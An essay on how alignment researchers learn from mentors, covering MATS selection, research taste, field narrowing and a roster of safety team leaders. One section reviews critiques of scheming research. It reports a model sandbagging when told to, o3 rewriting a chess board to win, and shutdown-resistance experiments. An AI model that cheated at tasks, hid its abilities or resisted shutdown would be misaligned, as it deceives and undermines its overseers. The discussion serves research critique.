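In 1998 a team from Glasgow spent a week in Moscow, and one of the Russians then spent a week in Glasgow. Neither visit produced a high Q, but the Russians' care and skill impressed the Glasgow physicists so much that they came to believe the Russians' result. They spent another three weeks on a crystal the Russian had left behind, trying 20 ways of suspending it, and never got a Q above about 20 million. The Russian then checked his notebooks and told them that this crystal was not as good as he had said.

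The Glasgow team still trusted him. He came back in the summer of 1999, and after spending 90 hours in the laboratory in a week, they measured a Q of over 100 million. A member of the team later repeated the measurement at Stanford without any Russians present.

The Glasgow team's confidence kept them working on a difficult measurement long enough to learn how to do it. Another physicist told Harry Collins much the same about the helium-neon laser, which takes great patience to start: "Once you know it will go you can do it." But the Glasgow team would presumably have persisted just as long if their Russian colleague had been sincere and skilful but mistaken.

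This danger is greater in alignment research, where mistakes can take much longer to discover. Nanda thinks a researcher needs some conviction to get through setbacks, but warns that people usually become confident well before their intuitions are any good. He advises researchers to write down their predictions and regularly pause to consider whether to give up.

There is some evidence that contact with a mentor gives alignment researchers confidence. Nanda says Olah's approval made him less insecure, and Naci Cankaya, a former MATS fellow now at MIRI, says in a testimonial on MATS's home page that the programme boosted his confidence "immeasurably". MATS chose that testimonial to attract applicants. In an alumni survey, another former fellow told MATS that the programme had been slightly negative overall and had made them feel they had no place in the field.

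Confidence is also hard to separate from ability. A mentor may encourage the pupils who are doing well, and doing well would probably have made them more confident anyway.

### Sponsorship

The Russian sapphire group had a well-placed sponsor before the Glasgow visits. Kip Thorne, one of Michael Nielsen's doctoral ancestors, had supported its leader, Vladimir Braginsky, in the West for two decades, and Braginsky was known there partly because of that support.

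Olah had a kind of sponsorship from an institution. He told 80,000 Hours that the main value of his Thiel Fellowship was the approval that came with it, not the money. Adults who had not supported his plans changed their minds once someone else had backed him.

In alignment research, a mentor's recommendation can determine who gets a job. The people MATS interviewed in late 2025 said that organisations had too few senior researchers to train many newcomers and could not risk hiring the wrong ones. They relied most on having worked with a candidate, or on a reference from someone they trusted. References from ordinary academics counted for little because, as one interviewee put it, "every professor says their students are brilliant".

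This makes sponsorship hard to tell apart from training. A trusted mentor's reference may accurately describe how well a pupil works, so the pupil might get the job for good reasons. But an equally able person whose supervisor is unknown in the field would find it harder to prove their ability.

MATS depends on such judgements at every stage and calls its system a "chain of trust". For winter 2024–25, 87 people applied to be mentors and asked for 223 fellows between them, when MATS expected to accept only 80 fellows. Twelve advisers from research organisations, AI companies, think tanks and funders rated the applicants. MATS generally accepted those who averaged at least 7 out of 10, and some with lower ratings to keep a variety of research. The mentors then selected the fellows. One reader objected that outsiders would find it hard to judge whether to trust the advisers, because MATS had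 not named them.

Getting a place at MATS has become much harder. The program accepted about a third of applicants in summer 2022 and 15 percent in winter 2023–24. It now reports accepting 4 to 7 percent, and says the strongest candidates have credible references and relevant work to show. For the round that begins in January 2027, MATS required every applicant to name two referees and take a reasoning test. It also assessed taste, coding or both in applicants who wanted to run experiments on AI systems. Mentors interview or test many of the remaining candidates, and MATS matches candidates with mentors based on both groups' preferences.

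### What MATS fellows report gaining

MATS tries to develop three qualities in its fellows: depth of technical skill, breadth of knowledge about the field, and taste. Its 63 fellows in winter 2023–24 reported improving by an average of 1.53 points in depth, 1.93 in breadth and 1.35 in taste on a ten-point scale.

Taste came last of the three, which fits Olah's view that it develops slowly. But nobody tested the fellows before and after the programme, and it is hard to know what one point on the taste scale means. A fellow who discovers how much there is to learn might rate their taste lower at the end than at the start.

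Harry Collins would also object to such surveys. He argued that researchers should not ask scientists directly where their tacit knowledge came from, because people do not acquire it in separate pieces they can remember receiving. One former fellow similarly told MATS in a 2024 survey that coming to understand the field was "an osmosis process and hard to attribute to specific people".

That survey reached 72 people, or 46 percent of the alumni of the first four programmes. Of these, 78 percent were working on alignment in a job, in an internship or independently. When asked how MATS had helped them apply for jobs, 49 percent said it had improved their skills, and 38 percent said it had given them a record employers could recognise. More than half had met a mentor or adviser through MATS.

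One fellow said the most valuable part of the programme was "rapidly internalizing the world-models of experienced alignment researchers", mostly through mentorship. But 82 percent of alumni said their peers were a significant part of the programme's value, compared with 72 percent for mentorship. A study of mentors alone would miss the influence of peers. Randall Collins's theory allows for it, since it includes circles of contemporaries as well as masters.

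MATS now says 75 percent of its pre-2026 alumni work in the field, while an earlier announcement gave a figure of about 80 percent. Both figures are high, but MATS picks people who already want to do this work. Over a third of the winter 2023–24 fellows said they would most likely have spent those months on alignment research anyway, with or without a mentor. Comparing alumni with applicants who narrowly missed a place would show much more about what the programme adds.

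The unsigned 2026 analysis also covers an alumni survey from 2025. Respondents could name several ways in which MATS had helped them:

| Benefit | Mentions |
|---|---|
| Research or technical skill | 32 |
| Stronger résumé | 30 |
| Professional connections | 24 |
| Reference from a mentor | 21 |

Skill was the most common answer, but the author writes in the summary that connections and résumés dominate the list and that alumni named skill less often. The summary makes more sense if the author added the other three answers together, which gives 75 mentions, but one person could have made several of them. The author also gives the number of respondents as both 123 and 106. Even if MATS confirms the source, these figures would support only the conclusion that alumni credit both what they learned and whom they met.

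### Whether guides can replace mentors

Olah and Nanda have both written public guides to research taste, which suggests that at least some of it can be put into words. Nanda thinks people mostly learn taste, and says it is neither mystical nor innate. He thinks part of it is knowledge people can state, such as how a transformer works or which questions in the field remain open.

*Research Taste*, a page on the forum LessWrong by Raemon, patrickdward and Robertson, collects posts that include advice from Ethan Perez on running experiments and Paul Christiano's account of his own research methods. Olah's guide quotes an essay in which Nielsen, who mentored him, recommends looking for fields that are in a mess, since they may contain simple ideas that nobody has found. Olah credits another reader with suggesting the passage, so this advice reached the guide through Nielsen's essay.

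Someone without a mentor can use much of this advice. Nanda tells readers to guess a paper's methods and results before looking at them and to keep a log of why their experiments worked or failed. Olah suggests reading the history of science and asking why some researchers worked on important problems that others ignored.

Olah thinks that having a mentor score a list of ideas is probably the most useful of his exercises, and Nanda calls mentors "perhaps the biggest accelerator". Their guides explain how to practise judgement and get it corrected, but they cannot supply the corrections, because the right score for an idea depends on the idea and on what others have already tried.

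Harry Collins's point about algebra applies here. A mentor could publish scores for a thousand old ideas, and the pupil would still have to decide which ones a new idea resembled. A list of rules is therefore unlikely to replace experience, though taste may still be learnable from reading, since people do learn from examples.

I think the guides show that researchers can write down more of their taste than people usually assume. An experiment could test whether the rest needs a mentor. Two groups of beginners would receive the same guides, but only one group would also get a mentor's scores, and independent judges would compare the projects they chose a year later. Olah and Nanda are experienced mentors, so their opinion is worth having, but neither has reported what happened to readers who followed their advice alone.

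### Coding agents and apprentices

Beginners have often started by doing the practical work on a senior researcher's project. Olah recommends this because they can learn a subject without having to lead the research. Coding agents, AI systems that write and run programs with little help, can now do much of the practical work.

The people MATS interviewed in late 2025 thought that AI coding agents had made it harder to be a beginner. Some teams at leading AI companies said their way of working had "completely changed" in three years, and that they were moving towards agents that build whole features by themselves. Senior engineers got more out of the agents because they could recognise and correct badly designed code. Junior engineers often accepted whatever the agent produced, and someone had to rewrite it later.

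The people MATS interviewed expected demand for junior technical workers to fall within two to five years, while taste and the ability to check an agent's work would become more valuable. If they are right, employers will want more of the judgement that beginners used to gain on the job, but will offer fewer of those jobs. However, MATS describes its report as a summary of impressions and did not measure what anyone had learned. MATS also trains people for these jobs, so it has some interest in concluding that they need more preparation.

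Agents might also make taste easier to learn. Olah wanted mentors to score ideas because testing one took months. If an agent can run a first experiment in a day, a pupil can quickly find out whether some ideas work and will depend less on the mentor's guess. Quick experiments would help less with choosing a long project or spotting a result that looks convincing for the wrong reason. A mentor and pupil could still work side by side, with the pupil watching which parts of the agent's code the mentor rejects.

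The 2026 taste test offers a little evidence that AI is already affecting how mentors judge beginners. The unsigned analysis reports that 24 applicants were flagged for misusing AI tools. They averaged 64.2, almost the same as the 64.4 for the top-rated group, but mentors ranked only three of them, compared with 26 of the 55 in the top group. If the figures are genuine, a good written answer no longer shows that an applicant has good taste, which gives mentors another reason to rely on people they have worked with.

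## How close mentorship can narrow a field

Mentors who rely on people they already know save time and avoid some bad hires. But if a few mentors train much of a field this way, many of its researchers may make the same mistakes.

One way close mentorship can narrow a field is that mentors may choose pupils who resemble them. An applicant who shares a mentor's view of which problems matter will seem to have good research taste.

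Pupils may also defer to their mentors' judgement. This is often sensible for beginners, who can do useful work on a project before they understand for themselves why it matters. But deference removes a check on the mentor. Suppose five researchers each judge correctly 70 percent of the time whether a project is promising. If they judge independently and vote, the majority will be right about 84 percent of the time. If four of them adopt the fifth's opinion, they will all agree but be right only 70 percent of the time. Not every pupil defers; Neel Nanda, for example, broke with Chris Olah.

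Mentors may control what their pupils work on and whether those pupils later get a reference or a job. A pupil may therefore disagree in private and still write the papers the mentor wants.

To separate these explanations, someone would have to ask pupils for their views before they met their mentors and again, in confidence, after the training. If mentors choose people like themselves, pupils will agree with their mentors from the start. If pupils defer, their views will shift towards their mentors'. If mentors mainly exercise control, pupils' published work will shift towards their mentors' views but their confidential answers won't. I know of no study that has done this with alignment researchers.

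### Shared beliefs and shared papers

In a 2024 paper, Shazeda Ahmed and four colleagues at Princeton CITP, a technology policy centre, studied the "epistemic culture" of AI safety, meaning how its members produce knowledge and decide what to believe. They examined web forums, career advice, forecasting, research papers and prize competitions, and concluded that several overlapping communities had merged into one with shared values and methods. Many of its members came from effective altruism, a movement that looks for the most effective ways to do good, or from groups worried about human extinction.

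In one account, recruitment and research reinforce each other. A student joins a reading group, follows the forums, takes a job at an AI company to reduce the risks, and helps shape what others think about AI.

The paper describes one community in detail and deliberately leaves out parallel ones, so it can't establish that AI safety is more uniform than other fields. The four activities it examines also don't include mentorship. The student in the example could have adopted the community's beliefs before meeting a mentor.

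People in the field also disagree more than outsiders might expect. *Big Picture AI Safety* (2024) reports interviews with 17 experts, many of whom thought the main danger was a takeover by misaligned AI. But the interviewer met more opposition to such standard views than expected. Some interviewees still listed insularity and a lack of independent thought among the community's mistakes. The sample was small and included no one from certain key organisations, so we can't tell from it how common either opinion is.

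Roytburg and Miller (2025), in *Mind the Gap! Pathways Towards Unifying AI Safety and Ethics Research*, measured a different kind of separation, between researchers in AI ethics and AI safety. Ethics researchers mostly study present harms such as biased decisions, while safety researchers pay more attention to loss of control and catastrophe. Roytburg and Miller started with 102,329 papers from 12 conferences between 2020 and 2025, and used keywords and then a language model to pick out the 6,442 on safety or ethics. They linked coauthors, keeping only those with at least two of these papers.

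In the study, 83.1 percent of the links joined two people in the same camp, a tendency called homophily. Among links involving a safety researcher, 73.5 percent were to another safety researcher, and the figure for ethics was 68.2 percent. The overall figure is higher because a link between the camps is included in both camps' figures but counted only once in the total. For every 100 links between the camps, there were about 277 within safety and 214 within ethics, so 491 of every 591 links were within a camp. If authors had ignored the camps, only about half of the links would have been within one.

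This calculation works only if every author belongs to one of two camps, but Roytburg and Miller themselves classified 51 percent of these authors as "mixed" because their papers used keywords from both fields. Producing the headline figure therefore must have meant either leaving out the mixed authors or assigning each of them to a side, and either choice makes the field look more divided than it is.

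The method also makes co-authors look alike. Roytburg and Miller classified people by the keywords in their papers, so co-authors both receive the keywords of any paper they write together. They checked their result by shuffling the labels and rewiring the network at random, but neither check removes this effect. I trust the direction of their finding more than its size.

Even a perfect measure of homophily would be little evidence of mentors' influence, since co-authorship within a camp doesn't prove that anyone deferred to a mentor. The study also leaves out preprints and forum posts, where much alignment research first appears. Because it compares safety with ethics, it can't detect narrowing within alignment research. The figure might not change even if every alignment researcher took up Olah's programme.

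### Control over topics

Bo, Aoyagui and colleagues (2026) provide more direct evidence of mentors discouraging a kind of research. For *Studying People to Study AI*, they surveyed 93 researchers in AI safety and ethics and interviewed 17. They wanted to know why so few studies in these fields collect data from people, for example by testing how a chatbot affects its users. Respondents in every discipline valued such research more than they practised it, though technical researchers favoured it less than those who study AI's effects on society.

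One interviewee's mentors opposed work with human subjects. Two others said their institutions or leaders did not recognise the value of such methods. A fourth, a PhD student, had an adviser who cared only about improving benchmark scores and building human-level AI. The student planned to "shoehorn in the things that I think are important" while making the thesis look like ordinary AI research.

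This student did not defer to the adviser, but the adviser still limited what the student could openly study. The adviser does not sound like an alignment researcher, so the case is better evidence about computer science departments than about alignment lineages.

Four interviews also can't show how often this happens. The survey asked about 12 obstacles, but not about an adviser's opposition. Respondents rated lack of time as the greatest obstacle (2.6 on a scale from 0 to 4), followed by lack of funding (2.3). One interviewee had planned a study that would have cost $300,000, while another put the cost of a computational paper at under $1,000. An adviser who steers a student away from human research may simply be giving practical advice. Bo and colleagues, who all do such research themselves, acknowledge that people who already liked it were more likely to volunteer for an interview.

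Funders can also limit which topics researchers study. The publication Transformer reports that a small, close-knit group of donors connected to effective altruism pays for many of the programmes that train alignment researchers, including MATS. The largest donor, Coefficient Giving (formerly Open Philanthropy), has given more than $205 million since January 2024 to groups working on advanced AI. It is also Transformer's main funder.

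Dan Hendrycks calls the surge of interest in mechanistic interpretability "misguided" and attributes it to Anthropic's leaders and associated grantmakers. Grants alone don't seem to explain the surge well. *A Genealogy of AI Safety*, an analysis posted on LessWrong, finds that interpretability receives about 37 times as much scientific attention as its roughly $1 million in grants would predict. Salaries at AI companies and the appeal of working with Olah or Nanda may each explain some of the difference.

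Students can also change what their mentors study. Naomi Saphra and Sarah Wiegreffe, who traced the different meanings of "mechanistic", suggest that some language researchers took up interpretability because students wanted advisers for it.

The same LessWrong analysis gives some reason to doubt that the field is narrowing. Government money overtook philanthropy around 2023, and 2024 was a record year for new organisations, even though money and attention concentrated on a few names. But a new organisation may continue an old lineage. METR, for example, began at Paul Christiano's ARC.

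### The comparison with ape-language research

In *Lessons from a Chimp* (2025), Summerfield, Luettgau and colleagues at the UK's AI Security Institute argue that a close community has produced weak evidence on the important question of "scheming", in which an AI system covertly and strategically pursues goals its makers did not intend. They compare this research with attempts in the 1960s and 1970s to teach apes human language.

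The chimpanzee Washoe learned 132 signs, and when she first saw a swan, she signed "water bird". Her trainers took this as evidence that she could combine words to make new meanings. They had raised her like a child and did not work out how often such a combination would occur by chance.

Herb Terrace, a psychologist at Columbia University, began with similar hopes for a chimpanzee he named Nim Chimpsky. But he recorded every session, and the videos showed that trainers were unknowingly prompting Nim's signs. Nim's longest "sentence", 16 signs long, was a jumbled request for an orange. After Terrace published his results, funders withdrew from the field.

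Summerfield and colleagues see the same faults in research on scheming: reliance on anecdotes, missing control conditions, unclear theory, and language that attributes human intentions to models. In one experiment, researchers told a model to answer dangerous questions wrongly, and it did. They presented the result as a warning that models might hide their abilities, but it could equally mean that models follow instructions.

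Another study reported that models cheated at chess. Summerfield and colleagues accept this for OpenAI's o3, which tried to rewrite the board in 74 percent of games. But they object that the study also counted unexpected moves as possible cheating, when the model might just have played badly.

One proposed check on experiments in which a model resists being shut down is to tell a model to recommend one dessert while informing it that another is better. If it wavers as it did in the shutdown experiments, the resistance may come from contradictory instructions rather than a wish to survive. Rajamanoharan and Nanda's study of Gemini reached a similar conclusion, so at least some people within an alignment lineage were also looking for ordinary explanations.

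Summerfield and colleagues partly blame the community's closeness. They write that most of these papers come from "a small set of overlapping authors" who expect human-level AI soon, which creates a risk of groupthink. This is plausible, but they do not count the authors, say who trained whom, or compare these papers with outsiders' work on the same question. Researchers without a shared mentor could make the same errors if they all worried about the same danger.

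A researcher who had worked on four of the criticised papers welcomed the critique and agreed that the field needed better controls, but thought that the need varied with the question:

- To find out how likely a model is to misbehave, researchers need controls, because they can make almost any behaviour common by asking for it.
- To find out whether a model is capable of something sophisticated, a single demonstration may be enough, provided luck can't explain it.
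- To disprove a claim that a model always follows its rules, one violation is enough.

This seems right, though a reader may still take a demonstration of the last kind as evidence about how models usually behave. The same researcher rejected the complaint about human language. Summerfield and colleagues compare a model to an actor, whose role reveals little about the actor's own beliefs. The researcher replied that people nearly always deal with the model in its role as an assistant, so that role's beliefs and desires are what matter for safety. Another commenter added that nobody can define deception without saying what the deceiver believes.

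Later work has tried to improve the evidence. *Scheming in the wild* (2026) accepts many of the criticisms but still finds the behaviour worrying, and proposes monitoring for incidents outside the laboratory. *Position* (2026), a paper calling for stronger evidence, extends the critique to the technical stages of an experiment. It also cites doubts about interpretability methods that Sharkey, Nanda and others raised in their survey. Researchers in a close community can evidently criticise their own methods, although outsiders may do it sooner.

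### What closeness makes easier

Alex Altair, an independent researcher, told Transformer that he finds it much easier to recruit people he knows, because he has to vet a stranger from scratch. Close colleagues also share a lot of context, so a pupil who already understands why a mentor worries about deceptive models can spend their first meeting discussing an experiment.

Mentors and their students can give each other feedback quickly. Marius Hobbhahn, who runs Apollo Research, said that even the fastest conferences take about three months to publish a paper, which he compared to "three years in the rest of the world". A mentor can point out a flaw the same afternoon. Conference feedback isn't always better, since some overworked reviewers have ChatGPT do their reviews.

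The alignment community became close partly out of necessity. David Krueger says most academics regarded alignment as "very fringe" until quite recently, so a newcomer in 2015 had few mentors to choose from. That excuse is weaker now that many university students want to study the subject.

Closeness can also waste researchers' time. Language researchers complain that newcomers to interpretability ignore their conferences and then rediscover methods that language researchers already had. When Krueger asked alignment researchers outside universities why they didn't publish in the usual places, a common answer was that everyone they wanted to talk to already worked with them. But these researchers may not have known whom else to talk to.

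### Proposed remedies

Bo and colleagues recommend co-supervision, visits to other groups and funded rotations, so that students don't depend on one adviser's interests. Co-supervision should weaken a mentor's control, because the student has a second person to ask for a reference, but it does less to reduce deference if both supervisors think alike. It may also be risky for students, since Wuestman and colleagues found that supervisors with very different expertise made both very good and very poor outcomes more likely.

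Bo and colleagues also want fellowships to offer places for research on people. They warn against "human-washing", in which researchers add a few participants to a badly designed study to make it look better supported.

Roytburg and Miller want safety and ethics researchers to share benchmarks, conference sessions and review panels. They also suggest doctoral workshops that require technical and social scientists to write together. That requirement would lower homophily automatically, so organisers would need another way to tell whether participants had learned anything.

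The most detailed proposal is in *Epistemic Norms for AI Safety and Alignment Research* (Navaie, July 2026). It sets out eight principles for research that makes safety claims, including independent verification and a structured record of what remains uncertain. Journals, funders and laboratories could score papers against these principles. Navaie allows four levels of disclosure because some details are dangerous or commercially secret.

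In a pilot, Navaie checked ten alignment papers. Nine discussed their limitations, but none cited an independent replication, an outside audit or an outside team's attempt to break its central claim. He concludes that such checks can't be common, but with so few papers, the true share could be as high as 27.8 percent by his own estimate. He also coded all the papers himself, and a new paper can't cite a replication that nobody has had time to do.

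Navaie also tested the scoring system on eight papers. Agreement between scorers was 0.79, where 0 is the level expected by chance and 1 is perfect. People can therefore apply the principles fairly consistently, but nobody has yet tested whether following them makes research more reliable.

Outside review would best counter deference if the reviewers came from a different lineage. Nanda's review of the paper by his former pupil Wes Gurnee would not have met that condition. Journals and companies could ask reviewers to declare such ties, as many already do with financial interests. They could then add a reviewer who had trained elsewhere, though that reviewer would need more of the background explained.

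## Do eminent alignment researchers have eminent mentors?

Randall Collins's first prediction is that eminent people have had eminent mentors more often than their less eminent peers have. If journals required reviewers to declare who had trained them, those declarations would also help to test it. Without such records, a test has to start from a list of eminent researchers, drawn up before anyone looks for their mentors. A search that started from eminent mentors, such as Chris Olah or Stuart Russell, would find their successful pupils but miss every successful researcher who learned from somebody obscure.

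### A roster of team leaders

In its 2025 review of technical AI safety, Arb Research names the leaders of most of Anthropic's safety teams. Seven of them run teams that do alignment research: Jan Leike, Samuel Bowman, Olah, Ethan Perez, Jack Lindsey, Amanda Askell and Evan Hubinger. For example, Perez's team works on control (limiting the damage a misaligned system could do), and Askell's team works on Claude's character.

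The review lists people at OpenAI and Google DeepMind without saying who leads what. Under the same rule, anyone on those lists qualifies if another source shows that they have led a safety team or group. At Google DeepMind, this adds four people. The interviewer Robert Wiblin describes Rohin Shah as head of AGI safety and alignment. Shah and Farquhar (2026), in *A Summary of Recent Work (July 2026)*, name Neel Nanda as leader of the interpretability team. Google DeepMind has also listed Anca Dragan and Allan Dafoe among the leaders of Shah's group. At OpenAI, it adds Johannes Heidecke, who ran safety systems until July 2026.

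That makes twelve people, and small changes to the rule would change the result. Shane Legg, the executive sponsor of Shah's group, is not on the review's list for the company. He is a former student of Marcus Hutter, so including him would add a leader with an eminent mentor. The roster also omits Anthropic's teams on misuse, social effects and model welfare. Deep Ganguli, who started the societal impacts team, has a doctorate in computational neuroscience, so including him would add another leader who trained in a different field.

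Leading a team is an imperfect measure of eminence because it favours people who want to manage others and whose employer needs a team. Holden Karnofsky, who co-founded Open Philanthropy, works at Anthropic but leads none of the teams in the review. Russell, Paul Christiano and Eliezer Yudkowsky are missing too. Sponsorship could also help a pupil become a team leader, as it can help a scientist win a prize.

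Ranking alignment researchers by h-index would partly reward their standing in other fields. MATS's *Sam Bowman* gives Bowman an h-index of 70, but this includes research on language that he did before he worked on alignment.

The review is also a rough guide. Its writers spent only about two hours on each entry and warn that an omission is not strong evidence about a person's relevance. After publication, a reader from AE Studio, a company in the review, pointed out that three titles listed as its work did not exist, and the list now gives real ones. It is easier to check who leads a team, though the review puts a question mark beside one of Anthropic's leaders, whom the roster leaves out.

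### The mentors of Bowman, Perez, Askell and Lindsey

Bowman earned his PhD at Stanford in 2016 for work on early neural network models of text, supervised by Christopher Potts and Christopher Manning. Potts confirms this in *Podcast episode*, an interview with Bowman, and lists Bowman in *Group* among the students for whom he was the primary adviser.

Manning was already eminent in language processing when Bowman arrived, having co-written a standard textbook on it in 1999. Potts was an established linguist, but it is harder to say whether he was eminent. Whether Bowman had an eminent mentor may therefore depend on whether both supervisors count or only Potts, his primary adviser.

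Manning and Potts have both moved closer to Bowman's field since supervising him. The Arb Research review includes a 2025 paper by Manning, Potts and Róbert Csordás on how language models use their many layers. It also lists Potts and another of his former students, Atticus Geiger, among people who test whether a network carries out a particular algorithm. Nothing suggests that Potts worked on safety when Bowman was his student, though his present work might lead someone to call him a predecessor in alignment.

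Perez completed his PhD at New York University under Kyunghyun Cho and Douwe Kiela, according to *Ethan Perez*, a profile by the research organisation FAR.AI. Cho was already well known for his papers on machine translation with neural networks. Neither adviser appears to have introduced Perez to alignment. According to 80,000 Hours' *Ethan Perez*, he came across the 80,000 Hours website as an undergraduate and then read Nick Bostrom's *Superintelligence*, a book on the dangers of highly capable AI.

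Perez says in *Ethan Perez*, a biography for a conference website, that he also spent time working with Bowman's group in New York. The biography describes only a collaboration, so Bowman does not count as his mentor. If Bowman did guide his research there, Perez had a mentor who was working on alignment.

Askell reportedly has a doctorate in philosophy from New York University, and Lindsey has one in theoretical neuroscience from Columbia. Their theses should name their supervisors, but until someone checks them and establishes how eminent those supervisors were, both researchers count as unknown.

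### What the roster shows

The table gives each leader's main mentor, or both doctoral advisers where there were two. Each mentor's standing is based on what they had done before the mentorship began, so a pupil's later success can't raise it. "Not traced" doesn't mean no record exists.

| Leader | Main mentor | Tie | Mentor's standing when the tie began | Field of that standing |
|---|---|---|---|---|
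| Jan Leike | Marcus Hutter | Doctoral | Eminent, for AIXI | Theory of AI |
| Samuel Bowman | Christopher Potts, Christopher Manning | Doctoral | Manning eminent, Potts established | Linguistics and language processing |
| Chris Olah | Michael Nielsen | Informal, closest to working | Eminent, for a textbook on quantum computing | Physics |
| Ethan Perez | Kyunghyun Cho, Douwe Kiela | Doctoral | Cho eminent, Kiela not traced | Machine learning |
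| Neel Nanda | Chris Olah | Working | Eminent, had led OpenAI's interpretability team | Alignment |
| Evan Hubinger | Paul Christiano, unconfirmed | Working | Eminent, for learning from human preferences | Alignment |
| Rohin Shah | Not traced | Doctoral | Not traced | Not traced |
| Jack Lindsey | Not traced | Not traced | Not traced | Not traced |
| Amanda Askell | Not traced | Not traced | Not traced | Not traced |
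| Anca Dragan | Not traced | Not traced | Not traced | Not traced |
| Allan Dafoe | Not traced | Not traced | Not traced | Not traced |
| Johannes Heidecke | Not traced | Not traced | Not traced | Not traced |

Five of the twelve leaders have a confirmed mentor, and all five had one who was already eminent in some field. Only Nanda had a mentor who was eminent in alignment. Hubinger would be the second if he or Christiano confirmed the internship at OpenAI.

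Depending on the unknown cases, between five and twelve of the leaders had a mentor who was eminent in some field, and between one and eight had a mentor who was eminent in alignment. The share among known cases is probably higher than the true share, because famous mentors are easier to find.

A stricter count would hold mentors to the same standard as their pupils. Among the confirmed mentors, only Olah had led a safety team before the mentorship began. The others qualify as eminent because of a textbook, a theory or influential papers, which are more subjective standards.

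Even a complete table could not confirm Collins's first prediction, because it would have no comparison group. One might include the 14 people at Anthropic whom the Arb Research review names but does not list as leading a team. At least two of them trained with people who already worked on alignment or interpretability. Johannes Treutlein learned from Hubinger at MATS, and Samuel Marks was a postdoc in David Bau's group. If others had similar training, Anthropic's team leaders may have had eminent alignment mentors less often than their colleagues.

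That result wouldn't refute Collins, since people who entered the field later had more alignment researchers to learn from and have had less time to be promoted. A fair comparison would require matching each leader with colleagues who began alignment research in about the same year, and searching equally hard for everyone's mentors.

### How selection alone could double the success rate

Even if someone collected a comparison group and found that people with eminent mentors were twice as likely to become eminent, the mentors might have contributed nothing, as an example with invented numbers shows.

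Of 200 new researchers, 120 have eminent mentors and 30 of these become eminent, or 25 percent. Of the other 80, 10 become eminent, or 12.5 percent. Now divide the same people by how able they were when they entered the field:

| | With an eminent mentor | Without one |
|---|---|---|
| Strong entrants | 27 of 90 (30%) | 3 of 10 (30%) |
| Weaker entrants | 3 of 30 (10%) | 7 of 70 (10%) |
| Everyone | 30 of 120 (25%) | 10 of 80 (12.5%) |

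Within each level of ability, an eminent mentor makes no difference. The doubling appears only in the bottom row because three-quarters of the pupils of eminent mentors were strong entrants, compared with one in eight of the others. Eminent mentors may have chosen strong entrants, or strong entrants may have sought them out, and either would be enough to explain this imbalance.

The bottom row would look the same if eminent mentors doubled their pupils' chances. If both groups had the same mix of strong and weaker entrants, ability at entry could not explain the difference, and teaching or sponsorship would be more likely explanations. Without information about the entrants, the totals can't show whether the difference comes from mentoring or from ability at entry.

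In practice, nobody can sort entrants this accurately. Suppose researchers use an admissions test that puts one person in five in the wrong group, regardless of mentor. Among those placed in the strong group, about 28 percent of people with eminent mentors would become eminent, compared with 17 percent of those without. In the weaker group, the figures would be 19 and 11 percent. Eminent mentors would seem to raise their pupils' chances by about 70 percent, even though they have no effect in this example.

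The error arises because each group in the test still mixes stronger and weaker people, and the stronger ones are more likely to have eminent mentors. Ma and colleagues' comparison of matched pupils has the same weakness.

A small field also has few of the most useful cases, which are strong entrants without an eminent mentor. The example has only ten. If one more of them succeeded, their success rate would rise from 30 to 40 percent, and eminent mentors would seem to do harm.

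### Why distant ancestors prove little

Lineages look more impressive the further back they go, partly because each generation adds more ancestors. If everyone has two mentors, a researcher has 30 ancestors within four generations (2 + 4 + 8 + 16).

Suppose that 3 percent of researchers are eminent and that each ancestor's eminence is independent of the others'. The chance that one particular ancestor is not eminent is 0.97, so the chance of having at least one eminent ancestor among 30 is

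1 − 0.97³⁰ ≈ 0.60

About 60 percent of researchers would therefore have an eminent ancestor within four generations, whether or not they were eminent themselves. The figure would be 6 percent for direct mentors, 17 percent within two generations, 35 percent within three and 85 percent within five.

Olah's line through Nielsen to the physicist John Wheeler has four ties, so it is about as surprising as a coin landing heads.

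The calculation is too simple. Ancestors overlap when two mentors had the same teacher, and eminent people may cluster in some lineages. Both would lower the chance that a given researcher has an eminent ancestor.

Eminent mentors usually train more people than others do, which raises the share of researchers who would have an eminent mentor by chance. If each trained five times as many, the eminent 3 percent would account for about 13 percent of all mentor-pupil ties. A quarter of researchers would then have an eminent direct mentor, and nearly 99 percent would have an eminent ancestor within four generations, even if eminence never passed from mentor to pupil.

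The same adjustment makes the roster less impressive. Some of the leaders on it chose from several laboratories, had more than one mentor and studied at universities with many well-known professors. Many of their classmates had eminent mentors too. Any test of Collins's theory should therefore focus on direct mentors and compare how often leaders and ordinary researchers had eminent ones.

### Whether eminence in another field counts

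Four of the five leaders with confirmed mentors had a mentor whose reputation came from outside alignment, so the result depends heavily on whether such mentors count as predecessors.

There is a good case for counting mentors from other fields, since alignment researchers have always brought skills from elsewhere. *A World in which AI Evaluates AI*, a conference paper, describes AI safety as "a space between fields" where universities, companies, nonprofits and governments exchange people and credentials. It finds that researchers with "hybrid credentials" connect the academic and commercial parts of the network. A mentor in machine learning or philosophy may therefore be a normal predecessor. Collins's chain from Whitehead to Bertrand Russell similarly began with mathematics lessons.

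A mentor from outside the field can also give a pupil confidence and standards of evidence. The table lists the field in which each mentor was eminent, but the pupil may have learned something else from them.

But counting mentors from every field makes Collins's prediction too easy to satisfy. Collins expects a master to show pupils which problems remain open, and a physicist who knows nothing about alignment can't do that for alignment. If any distinguished professor counts, the test partly measures whether researchers attended good universities.

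Counting only alignment researchers as mentors creates the opposite problem. The field had few eminent people when most of these leaders trained, so most of its older leaders would lack an eminent mentor by this definition, regardless of what mentors contribute.

It would be more useful to ask whether the pupil's alignment research uses something the mentor was known for. Leike qualifies through his work on AIXI, though much less clearly through his later work on reward modelling. Bowman and Perez probably qualify too, because both trained in building and studying neural networks that process language, and alignment researchers came to need those skills when language models became their main concern.

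Olah is a doubtful case, because he used Nielsen's knowledge of neural networks, and Nielsen was eminent for something else. A mentor in philosophy could also count. Askell works on what character an AI should have, which is partly a question of ethics, and the Arb Research review lists the philosopher David Chalmers among people who work on interpretability.

This test has its own weakness, because almost any pupil uses something a former teacher knew. Two judges who didn't know which mentors were famous could assess each case separately, and researchers could then check how often the two judges agreed.

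### Collins's four predictions

In alignment research, nobody has tested the first prediction, that eminent researchers have had eminent mentors more often than their peers. The known cases fit if mentors from any field count, but most don't if the mentors must come from alignment. Either way, these cases don't show how often peers had eminent mentors. Ma and colleagues' study makes the prediction plausible for science in general, but it covered established fields with many more potential mentors.

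The roster doesn't directly support the second prediction, that personal contact adds something to reading. Perez chose the field after reading about it, which shows that a future leader can enter the field through reading. But he also had two doctoral advisers, so we can't tell from his career how far reading alone would have taken him. Nanda's account of learning from Olah is better evidence, but Nanda could also read everything Olah published. The best support still comes from outside the field, especially from Waldinger's study of the German professors the Nazis expelled.

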